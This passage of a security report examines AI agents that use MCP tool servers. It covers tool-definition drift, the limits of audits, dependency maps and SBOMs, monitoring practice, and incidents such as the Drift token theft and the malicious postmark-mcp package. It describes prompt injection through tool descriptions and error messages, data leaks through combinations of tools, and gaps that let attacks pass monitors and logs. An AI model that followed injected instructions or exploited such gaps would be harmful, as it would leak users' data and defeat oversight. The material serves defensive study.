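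Definition pinning can produce a lot of approval requests. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) ran 604 releases of 39 public servers and compared the tool lists of successive releases. A client that asked about every changed definition would have made 2,004 requests about existing tools. Fifteen popular third-party servers caused 1,895 of these, or about 126 each. People are unlikely to read them all carefully, given that Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they answered more requests.

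Ameur and colleagues suggest asking only when an update lets the agent send a tool something it couldn't send before. For example, an update to Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, let the agent choose which program would interpret its commands. The update would have passed a compatibility check because all the old calls still worked, but a rule written for one interpreter may not be safe with another.

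Of 580 changes that left old calls working, 412 widened a tool's inputs. At least 76 added or widened an argument that strongly affects the result, such as where data goes or which project the tool changes. These 76 were concentrated in a few servers, so they are evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is. The proposed rule would have made 645 requests, about a third as many as pinning the whole definition.

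The rule achieves part of this reduction by ignoring descriptions and titles, which were the only things that changed in 807 of the 2,004 cases. An attacker could therefore add malicious instructions to a description without triggering a request. A firm using the rule would need to check descriptions separately.

Most current clients provide neither kind of check. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products on 30 September 2026: three software kits, four applications and a scanner. They ran four of them, read the source code of one and relied on documentation for the other three. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine prompted for new approval when a tool's inputs widened. The code editor VS Code keeps approvals after such a change because it ties them to the tool's name. Vercel's software kit can report a changed definition, but only if the developer turns the feature on.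 The scanner, mcp-scan, compared only descriptions, and its developers removed that comparison in a later version.

The remaining two products, Claude Desktop and Cursor, have closed source code, and their documentation describes no such check. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code automatically refreshes its tools when a server announces a change. An undated bug report on Cursor's forum, *MCP*, however, describes both Cursor and Claude Code ignoring these announcements until the user restarted the session. Ignoring an announcement delays the new definition, but the user still gets no warning when it arrives.

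### What a clean audit can miss

Audits are good at finding servers that anyone can reach, weaknesses with a recognisable pattern, and changes in published text, but they do not cover much of what the property firm's agent relies on. No public audit covers the firm's own document server. Kraishan had no code for a third of the registry, and Padilla could not test servers that run only on their users' computers. The firm could run the same kind of scanner on its private tools, but the published precision figures might not apply to those tools.

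An audit of tool descriptions also misses instructions that arrive later, in a tool's replies. Li and Gao planted malicious text in descriptions and in error messages, and tested both on four applications with three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The error messages usually worked at least as well as the descriptions. A server could behave normally during an audit, then send malicious error messages once the firm had started using it. Other risks appear only when an agent combines two tools that are each safe alone.

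Repeated live tests can catch some changes in behaviour, but only if the test inputs trigger them. *ProbeID* tested an agent on 16 tasks using tools from four servers. The researchers secretly replaced some tools with versions that had the same descriptions but returned wrong values. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 of the 16 tasks without any check, and in nine when the researchers added a check that compared each tool's replies with up to 512 recorded ones.

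The remaining errors came from two tools whose recorded requests never triggered the changed behaviour. One of them worked on data from earlier calls, but the test requests referred to data that had never been stored. The benchmark scored the agent as successful on every task, with or without the check, so its results did not show that some values were wrong.

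## Maps of dependencies and of tools used together

Two tool servers that each pass an audit may still cause harm when the agent uses both, because it can carry text from one to the other. The property firm needs a map of the agent's dependencies to find such cases.

### Declared and observed connections

The simplest map is a diagram with a box for each component and an arrow for each connection. The firm's map would have boxes for the model, the application, its software libraries (with version numbers), the tool servers and the outside services they call. A more useful map also includes the permissions behind each connection, the direction of data flow, and the tasks one agent may hand to another. These details help the firm work out how far damage could spread if an attacker took over the weather server.

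The firm can build the map from declarations, such as configuration files and permission grants. These exist before the agent starts work, so the firm can use them before approval. They also include connections that nobody has used yet. But they may be wrong or out of date, for example because of silent drift.

It can also build the map from observed traffic, using traces and network records, which can reveal connections not listed in any file. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026), for instance, describes software that watches for modules a program loads only while it runs. However, a month of records will leave out a service that the agent calls once a year. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that tools may act outside the area an operator monitors. They add that operators can't always see when an agent starts further agents or passes a task down a long chain.

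The differences between the two maps are useful. If the agent contacts a service that no declaration mentions, the connection may be unapproved. If the traffic never shows the agent using a declared permission, the firm may be able to revoke it. But an agent that someone set up without telling the firm's security staff might appear in neither map.

The five-country guidance recommends one such comparison. It says developers should keep a registry of trusted agents, periodically check it against the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't in it. When one agent delegates its powers to another, the delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted what. The guidance also asks for a trusted registry of outside components. Together with the allow list of tools and versions and the logs of tool use, these records would provide much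 of the information needed for both maps.

### Software bills of materials

The most established record of this kind is the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a piece of software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies set out what it should contain in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. For each component, the list gives details such as its name, version, producer and licence, and which other component includes it. It should also cover the components that those components need, at every level. Each new version of the software should have its own SBOM.

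The list has to be complete because organisations use it to rule out exposure to reported flaws. When somebody reports a flaw in a library that isn't on the document server's list, the firm can conclude that the server is unaffected only if the list has no gaps. CISA therefore wants authors to state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. OWASP CycloneDX, one of the two most widely used formats, also lets authors mark a list as complete, incomplete or of unknown completeness.

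SBOMs work better for software that customers install than for services that run elsewhere. CISA notes that cloud providers change their software so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both providers and customers.

An SBOM also doesn't show what access an agent has been given. Suppose two firms install the same release of the roof agent, one with a token that can read a single diary and the other with a token that can edit every diary in the company. Both firms have the same SBOM, although a mistake at the second could do far more damage. Either firm could also connect another tool server tomorrow without installing a new version of the agent, so no new SBOM would be due.

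A tool server also influences the agent through the text it sends. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that reviewers therefore need to know what the server sends the agent about its tools, including their descriptions and inputs, as well as which package is installed.

### Extensions to AI and to agents

CISA's document applies to AI software but adds no elements for it. It refers readers to *Software Bill of Materials for AI*, guidance that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. That guidance groups its elements into seven clusters, which cover the SBOM itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

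The infrastructure cluster gives "tools used by the AI system" as an example of software to list, and the description of data flows may include the interfaces of outside services and the protocols agents use to communicate. The firm could therefore record the weather server and the link to the email agent.

The guidance has no element for tools an agent finds or chooses while running, and none for what each tool is allowed to do. Access controls appear only as an example of a security measure. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding the system's level of autonomy, which would help judge the damage a compromise could cause. It decided against a separate element, noting that countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. The guidance is voluntary, and ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, expects it to change as AI develops.

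*Inspect with AgBOM*, from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, goes further. It describes an inventory that updates whenever a tool, MCP server, model, memory or other agent appears, disappears or changes its capabilities. The inventory would add a tool that the agent discovered halfway through a task, for example. The specification is still a working draft for CycloneDX, and OWASP is looking for help with versions for two other formats.

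The announcement *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* describes a format that would record both declared behaviour (which tools an agent may call and where a person must approve an action) and observed behaviour (what the system has done). The developers planned to release it in autumn 2026 and expected the standards body Ecma International to approve it that December. The second edition of the existing standard, ECMA-424, dates from December 2025.

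Researchers have proposed their own versions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes adding an agent's standing instructions and initial memory to the list but offers no software for doing so. Dutta and Moharir (2026) built a working version in *AgentRiskBOM*. Their record covers an agent's autonomy, tool permissions, credentials, approval rules, delegation and logging, and they filled it in for 13 open-source agents.

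Dutta and Moharir find that the record covers 14 of 16 relevant features, compared with 1 for an ordinary SBOM and 1.5 for one extended to AI. This is weak evidence that the record is better, because they designed the scoring scheme themselves with agents in mind, and it includes approval rules, which an ordinary SBOM was never meant to record.

They also made 33 changes to the records, such as widening a permission or removing an approval step, and their software identified the type of change every time. This shows that a program can compare two structured files. Keeping the file accurate is harder in practice. If an administrator widens the calendar token's permissions and nobody updates the file, the software cannot detect the change.

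### Capabilities spread across servers

A map is most useful when the danger comes from a combination of tools. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied leaks of private data that require an agent to have three capabilities: taking in text that a stranger may have written, reading private data, and sending text to the outside. None of these capabilities is a flaw. An email tool, for example, has to be able to send messages.

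The researchers collected 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools from two public catalogues and a list on GitHub, keeping only servers that were easy to install and run. A language model read the tool descriptions and picked out 5,666 tools that might have at least one of the capabilities. The researchers then had an agent try these tools, and three people checked the results. They confirmed that 1,062 tools (8.7% of all tools) on 370 servers (27.2% of all servers) had at least one of the capabilities.

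| Capability | Servers that had it |
|---|---|
| Take in text from outside | 128 |
| Read private data | 155 |
| Send text to the outside | 96 |
| All three | 2 |

A reviewer who looked at one server at a time and rejected only those with all three capabilities would pass 1,358 of the 1,360. But people often connect an agent to several servers. Ten of these servers picked at random would have about a 21% chance of having all three capabilities between them, compared with 0.15% for a single server. The true figure for office work may be higher, because people don't choose servers at random, and someone setting up an office assistant will often want it to read web pages, open files and send email.

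Zhao and colleagues also tested whether such combinations cause leaks. They ran ten sets of three tools, nine of them drawn from different servers, ten times each with malicious text planted in the outside source. The agent worked without human approval. Private data leaked at least once with nine of the ten sets, and in 36 of the 100 runs. The tools in the set that never leaked had little in common, and the researchers suggest this made it hard to get the model to use them together.

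The leak rate depends heavily on the model. In another test, with one set of tools, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never leaked, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in most runs. Newer models have replaced all four, so the 36% rate is weak evidence about current agents. The counts of capabilities are more likely to still apply, because what the tools can do doesn't depend on the model.

Those counts are probably too low, because about 30% of the servers required accounts with outside services that the researchers had difficulty getting, for example because registration needed a credit card or proof of a business. Other servers needed elaborate set-ups or didn't run reliably. The 27.2% isn't comparable with the 15.2% of servers in Kraishan's census that had a weakness, because the 27.2% includes servers with useful abilities that an attacker could misuse, whether or not their code has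 flaws.

### More tools that act

How much harm a combination of tools can do also depends on what the tools can change. In March 2026, Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute published *How are AI agents used?*, a study of 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers, taken from GitHub and Smithery, a catalogue of servers. Stein used a language model to sort the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human experts agreed with the model's classifications 81% of the time.

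Action tools made up 36% of the tools but 65% of downloads over the whole period. Their share of monthly downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer, drove much of the rise. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems, but the number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

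The download figures measure use only roughly. Stein could get them for only 3,854 of the servers, and a download doesn't show that an agent called a tool. The method also counts one installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool for reading files and nine for editing them, each installation adds nine uses of action tools, even if the user's agent only reads files. Stein collected each server's tools only once, so the study can't show whether individual servers gained more powerful tools over time.

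Stein calls the results a lower bound on the actions available to agents because the study leaves out private tools, custom connections, and tools that developers distribute in other ways. That makes the number of tools a lower bound, but the true share of action tools could still be lower than 65% if companies' private tools mostly read data.

Maps become less informative as general-purpose tools become more common. The weather server has one arrow, to the forecasting service. A browser tool can read almost any website and type into almost any form, so its arrow leads to the whole internet. Zhao and colleagues found two tools that each had all three capabilities, including one that runs any command the agent gives it. If an agent has such a tool, the firm can't use the map to rule out much. The firm could make the map more informative by limiting the browser to a list of approved sites or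 replacing it with several narrower tools.

### Three harmless-looking tools

Suppose the property firm builds an agent to order supplies from an online marketplace, where independent sellers describe their own products and receive the orders. The agent has three tools:

| Tool | Takes in outsiders' text | Reads private data | Sends text outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue: downloads the sellers' product descriptions | Yes | No | No |
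| Site notes: opens the firm's notes on each building, including alarm codes | No | Yes | No |
| Order form: places an order, with a free-text note to the seller | No | No | Yes |

A reviewer could reasonably approve each tool on its own, because the catalogue tool can't open the firm's notes, the site notes tool can't send them anywhere, and the order form can't read them. But the same agent uses all three. A seller's product description enters the same context as the alarm codes, and the agent can write anything from that context in the note on the order form. The map therefore contains a path by which a seller could influence the agent and then receive private data.

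The firm can break the path by removing any one of the three capabilities. The easiest change is probably to replace the free-text note with a few fixed choices, such as "leave at the gate". Moving the site notes to a second agent would help only if that agent refused to pass on the codes. Otherwise the ordering agent could ask for them, and the path would still exist with one more step, so the map needs to include delegation between agents.

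The firm can find such paths without examining every combination of tools. For each agent, it can check whether every column contains at least one "yes", counting the tools of any other agents that agent can call on. The drawback is that many useful agents will be flagged. The roof agent reads contractors' documents, opens the shared calendar and can have emails sent, so it has all three capabilities too. The firm can't tell from the map alone which of the two agents is more likely to leak something.

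It also can't show whether anyone has used the path. A map built from observed traffic might confirm that the ordering agent has called all three tools, but the agent may have called them on different days and for unrelated orders. To find out whether an alarm code reached a seller, the firm would have to search the trace for the text of the notes.

Even if a code does appear in a note, the map doesn't show why the agent put it there. The site manager may have asked the agent to include it so that a driver could deliver after hours, or the agent may have followed an instruction hidden in a product description. The connections are the same in both cases, so the firm would need to compare the note with the manager's request.

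Finally, the firm's map may stop at the marketplace, which might store its orders with a cloud company, pass addresses to couriers and use its own agent to answer sellers' questions. Unless the marketplace discloses these arrangements, the firm can only mark them as unknown, as CISA recommends for gaps in an SBOM. Marking them is still useful, because if a cloud company that isn't on the map reports a breach, the firm will know to ask the marketplace whether its orders were affected.

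## What practitioners and organisations report

Public evidence on how organisations manage deployed AI agents comes from workshops, surveys, product documentation and a few companies' usage records. The usage records show what people did, while the other sources mostly show what people said they did or what vendors chose to publish.

### Problems that practitioners describe

In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked people who build, use and test AI systems what makes those systems hard to monitor after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March, reports their answers. The Center held three online workshops in April and May with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two were by invitation, with 33 and 26 people, and 157 people attended the third. The team also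 reviewed 87 papers, none later than June 2025, so the review does not include MI9 or Kraishan's census.

Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments and excerpts from the papers by theme, which gave six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays reliable
- human factors: how people and the system affect one another
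- security: attacks and misuse
- compliance: laws, standards and internal rules
- large-scale impacts: effects on society

The categories are useful because a system can do well in one and badly in another. A weather server that answers every request within a second but gives the wrong forecasts would pass operational monitoring and fail functionality monitoring.

The workshops covered generative AI in general, but many of the complaints apply to agents. Participants had no agreed standards for monitoring and often didn't know what to measure. They also lacked baselines and thresholds for when a deviation needs review. Correct answers to compare with are often late, expensive or unavailable. The property firm could easily count how many inspections its agent moves each week, but the count means little without an estimate of how many it should have moved.

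Participants also had trouble collecting logs from systems spread over many machines. One of the papers adds that messages between agents take time to arrive, so nobody can record the state of every agent at the same instant. Logs from outside applications may be completely unavailable. "We just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data," one participant said. Employees' use of AI services through personal accounts or devices was another difficulty, since an employer's own logs would probably miss it.

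Vendors add AI features to existing products faster than some customers can check them. Pan and colleagues' interviews, described below, support this complaint. One team they interviewed kept old models running alongside the new ones because newer models can break an agent's workflow.

Better logs create a privacy problem. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and timestamps and details of an agent's actions could identify a user even without a name. If the property firm kept the results of every calendar lookup, its monitoring log would also contain the calendar entries for disciplinary hearings.

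Participants also mentioned cost, especially for long agent tasks and when a person has to review the output. Organisations struggle to hire people who can run the monitoring, and vendors have little reason to build it if customers won't pay. One participant described waiting months for permission to run a field study.

Participants complained that organisations don't know what to do after an alert, which bears more directly on risk assessment than their other complaints. They asked who is responsible for fixing a problem and who has the power to act on it. If nobody at the property firm is allowed to suspend the calendar token, even a correct alert changes nothing. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Dempsey and colleagues had answered that in a footnote in 2011, so some of the confusion may arise because people haven't read the existing guidance.

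Comments like these can show that a problem exists and how it arises, so they are a good source of questions for a firm to ask itself, but they can't show how common the problem is. The organisers asked about gaps and barriers, so they would have heard little about monitoring that works. One participant could supply several comments, and the quotations come from notes because nobody recorded the sessions. Rao and colleagues do not report how often the two reviewers agreed.

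Even comparisons between the categories are uncertain. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. But they found many of the papers by following citations from five starting papers, so the difference might only reflect the choice of those five.

### Surveys of unknown agents and incidents

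In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, reported that 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems and that 65% had experienced an agent-related incident in the past year. The figures come from 418 IT and security professionals who answered an online survey in January. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Alliance's analysts processed the answers.

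The 82% figure means less than the announcement suggests. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments*, these respondents had discovered, within the past year, at least one "AI agent or workflow" that security or IT staff hadn't known about. Some of the workflows may be simple automations that no one would call an agent. The figure would also include an organisation that found a forgotten agent and shut it down the same day, but not one that never looked, so better dependency mapping could raise it. It is evidence that many inventories had been incomplete, but it doesn't measure how many unknown agents are running now.

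The Alliance argues that the discoveries of unknown agents contradict the claim by 68% of respondents that they had strong visibility into their agents. But an organisation could be confident because it has just searched for unknown agents and found some. The contradiction is more plausible for the 41% who had found unknown agents more than once.

The incident figure is harder to interpret because the press release doesn't define an incident. Every organisation that reported one also reported harm to its business, most often data exposure. This is odd because security teams usually deal with many incidents that do no damage. Respondents may have counted only serious incidents, or the wording of the questions may have led them to report some harm.

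Five days earlier, the Alliance had announced another survey, commissioned by the agent-security company Zenity. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year, 18 percentage points fewer than in the Token Security survey. A random sample of 418 would have a margin of error of about five points, but people who choose to answer an online questionnaire aren't a random sample. Differences in wording or respondents could explain the gap. The gap is a good reason not to use either figure to estimate how often organisations have incidents. Both sponsors also sell products that look more necessary when the figures are high.

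The answers about ordinary practice may be more useful to the firm. The full survey report, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), found that monitoring was largely periodic at 59% of organisations, which doesn't help to stop an individual email. Of the respondents, 38% said that a person must approve an action outside the agent's permitted scope, 24% said that the system must log it, and only 11% said that the system blocks it automatically.

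Organisations seem better at starting agents than at retiring them. In the same survey, 68% reviewed agents' permissions and 59% clearly documented each agent's purpose, but only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. If the property firm replaced its roof agent and forgot to cancel the old token, anyone who obtained that token could still edit the calendar.

### How teams limit deployed agents

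*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 306 people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams. The analysis uses the survey answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. The researchers had no monitoring product to sell. Most work at universities, though some are at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and several technology companies supported the work with gifts. The published results cover how teams build and check agents, so they can't confirm or refute the Alliance's incident figures.

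Most of these teams limited what their agents could do on their own. About 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. The interviewed teams gave some agents read-only access, tested others' changes in isolation before applying them, or limited an agent to the permissions of the employee using it. They prioritised the quality of an agent's work over security and relied largely on these limits to keep the agent secure. Yet 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data, and an agent with read-only access can still reveal such data even though it can't delete it.

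Of the 31 teams that reported how they checked whether an agent's work was correct, 74% relied on people, 52% on language models and 42% on fixed rules. Many used more than one method. Because so few teams answered, the true share relying on people could be between 57% and 86%, even if these teams were a random sample.

Every interviewed team that used a language model as a judge combined it with human review. In some teams, the model passed answers it scored as doubtful to experts, who also checked a random sample of the answers it scored as safe. Without that sample, a team might never discover that the judge was confidently wrong. Some errors take much longer to appear. For an agent that handles insurance approvals, the first sign of a mistake may be a financial loss or a delay to a patient's treatment.

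These teams are probably more careful, or at least more successful, than average. Many came from the researchers' own professional networks, and all had an agent good enough to release to users. Pan and colleagues collected the data between April and November 2025 and warn that the percentages are not fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Agents can now work for much longer without help, so the ten-step figure may be out of date.

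### What developers tell their customers

A firm that buys an agent can monitor only what the product lets it see. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched the public documentation of 30 prominent agents, as it stood at the end of 2025. Ten provided a detailed record of actions and the model's visible reasoning. Six showed only a summary of the reasoning, without detailed records of tool use. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or told users only when they had reached their usage limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the researchers couldn't tell whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

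Stopping an agent can also be difficult. The documentation described a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no such control for four others, even though those agents worked autonomously. On some business platforms, customers can only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. On such a platform, the property firm would have to shut down its billing agent as well to stop a fault in the roof agent.

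Outside services may not be able to monitor an agent either. Only seven of the 30 products published stable identifiers that websites could use to recognise their traffic, and six presented themselves as ordinary web browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which let websites verify where they came from.

Staufer and colleagues' index covers eight safety topics for each of 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Developers may have safeguards that they haven't documented publicly, so the index is better evidence of what a customer could find out before buying than of what developers do internally.

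### How often people step in

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real use. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, and they mostly concern programming.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and that 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. The researchers checked the method by hand and found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so 73% is probably too high. Claude detected human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, where a mistake might be harder to notice.

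Anthropic couldn't reliably connect separate calls into sessions, or tell whether an apparent financial trade was real or part of a test. It also couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later. A model supplier can therefore have a million records without knowing what the agents achieved. The property firm has far fewer records, but it can ask the contractor whether the message arrived.

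Anthropic can see more of how people use Claude Code because it runs the whole product. New users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that, with experience, people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

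That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of safety. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed. This suggests that they can be critical when they have something substantial to read, but they may also reject a plan because they dislike the design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgement. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is much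 better evidence of inattention.

Programmers describe themselves as more careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of surveyed software practitioners said they paid close attention to permissions, while 25.2% said their attention was limited or had declined. Asked how they oversee agents, with more than one answer allowed, 52.3% said they checked the result at the end, 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring and 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. One interviewee said that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of using it. Checking at the end works reasonably well for unreleased code, but not for the roof agent's emails, which would already have been sent.

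People who review an agent's work can be poor judges of it. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares ways of deciding whether a business agent completed its task, using records from real use. For one agent, human reviewers were right in 67.9% of cases, a language model in 75.6%, and the two together in 82.1%. The published error rates imply that this agent completed only about a third of its tasks, so someone who marked every task as a failure would have been right about 67% of the time, almost as often as the human reviewers.

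The reviewers recognised more of the completed tasks than the model did (73.1% against 53.8%). The comparison has no confidence intervals, and deciding whether a task is finished is different from spotting an attack. Still, a firm that plans to rely on human review should measure its reviewers' accuracy, as it would for an automated monitor.

### How often monitors raise alerts

Companies have published very little about alerts from monitors in everyday use, but OpenAI has released some counts for a system that monitors its own employees' programming agents. According to the technology news site IT Brief UK, the system covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity level. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, or about seven a day, which is few enough for people to investigate.

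Many of the 1,000 came from OpenAI staff testing the system, so the number of genuine problems was smaller. The counts don't include problems the monitor missed.

Anthropic reports that at one customer, the payroll software company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May included an action that auto mode refused. Anthropic calls this evidence that the monitor is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks", but wrong refusals alone could produce the same figure. If errors are independent and occur at the 0.4% rate found for Anthropic employees' calls, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless calls would include a refusal. Gusto would have to check a sample of the refused actions to find out how many refusals were useful, and a sample of the allowed actions to find out what auto mode had missed.

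## Incidents in which trusted tools and workflows were misused

An agent can do serious harm while every entry in its log looks normal. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with an invented scenario in the five-country guidance. An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output without checking it. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the procurement agent uses and, through it, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off and the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

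The logs look legitimate because they are accurate. An audit log typically records which identity acted, what it did and when, and the procurement agent did approve the payment. This kind of log doesn't record whose wishes the agent was carrying out, which a reviewer would also need to know.

### Confused deputies and organisational trust

The agencies use the scenario as an example of a confused deputy. The term dates from 1988, when the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the computer can run) on a machine that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics. The same folder held the billing records. A customer who had no access to those records gave the compiler the name of the billing file as the place to put its output, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating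 system had checked only whether the compiler could write to the folder.

An agent is easier to trick than a compiler because it may treat any text it reads as a request, and its credentials work no matter who wrote that text.

The procurement scenario also depends on organisational trust: people and other agents accept an action because an approved identity or workflow produced it. A finance department might pay an invoice because the procurement agent approved it, without checking the order again. This is reasonable, since an agent would be of little use if somebody repeated all its checks. But an attacker who controls one minor tool can then exploit the trust that others place in the agent.

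Mistakes can also be hard to trace. In another of the agencies' scenarios, several agents together approve a payment or update a record, and the result is wrong. Each agent has a narrow role and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can easily tell which agent caused the error.

The absence of alerts in the procurement scenario is an assumption, and a rule that compared each payment with an order might have triggered an alert. Public cases are a better guide to what monitoring, maps and audits detect, although some are demonstrations in which researchers attacked systems they had set up themselves, rather than real compromises.

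### Stolen tokens from a chatbot integration

The best-documented real compromise began at Salesloft, a sales-software company that owns Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites. Many Drift customers had used OAuth tokens to connect the chatbot to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts.

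*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google's investigators believe the attacker mainly wanted passwords and access keys, and they found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

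The attacker used the chatbot's credentials directly, so this wasn't a confused deputy attack, and none of the investigators' accounts describes anyone manipulating the chatbot. Salesforce accepted the requests because the credentials belonged to an approved integration. The same theft could have happened with a chatbot that contained no AI, so the case is evidence about integrations in general more than about agents.

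One of the victims was the internet security company Cloudflare (2025), which used Drift to let website visitors contact it and later published a detailed timeline. The Record reported what the security firm Mandiant found at Salesloft itself. Together, the accounts give this sequence:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | An intruder has access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it keeps code |
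| 12 August | The attacker first logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 13 August | The attacker takes some customer data |
| 17 August | The attacker copies the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the record of the job |
| 20 August | Salesloft cancels Drift's Salesforce tokens and posts a notice |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft tell Cloudflare about the misuse |
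| 2 September | Cloudflare tells its affected customers |

Cloudflare learned of the theft from its suppliers, six days after the main export. It searched the stolen text, found 104 access tokens for its own services, and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Evidence of the attack existed while it was happening. The attacker hid the main trace of the export by deleting the job, but Cloudflare reconstructed events from the remaining logs. Larsen and colleagues also report that the deletions did not affect the logs. Cloudflare now advises companies to set alerts for large exports and for log-ins from unfamiliar locations, though it admits that logs of traffic between two outside suppliers can be hard to capture.

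We can only infer whether such alerts would have stopped this theft. The attacker logged in about 21 hours before first taking customer data and four and a half days before the main export. An alert at the first log-in would therefore have given staff time to cancel the token, while one triggered by the export would have reached them as the export finished. Cloudflare also believes the attacker had worked out how much activity would go unnoticed, so a simple limit on volume might have failed.

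Narrower permissions would probably have helped more. A chatbot that lets visitors contact a company may need to create new support cases, but it's hard to see why it would need to read all the old ones. Shorter-lived credentials look less promising here, because Cloudflare now replaces its integration secrets every week and the attacker needed less than five days.

A dependency map could have shown customers which of their systems Drift could reach. In a notice on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to renew the connection between Drift and Salesforce. But Krebs on Security (2025) points out that Salesloft didn't say in the notice that anyone had stolen tokens, so even a customer with a perfect map would not have known how urgent the matter was.

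Salesloft also indicated at first that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. A customer that had recorded only its Salesforce connection would have had to go back and find its other Drift connections.

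It's harder to judge what Salesloft could have done. Mandiant found that the intruder had added a guest user to the GitHub account, which a routine review of accounts might have revealed. But CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruder got into GitHub or into the cloud system that held the tokens, or why the tokens were there.

### Tools that changed after people trusted them

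An attacker can also alter a tool that people already use, which didn't happen to the Drift integration. Postmark, a service that sends email for other software, has an official MCP server. In September 2025 a developer published a copy of it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public library of software packages. The early versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 secretly sent a copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled.

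This was a real malicious server, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that researchers described it as the first they had found in public use. OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, also lists it. The entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), is dated 26 September and gives the version in which the package turned malicious.

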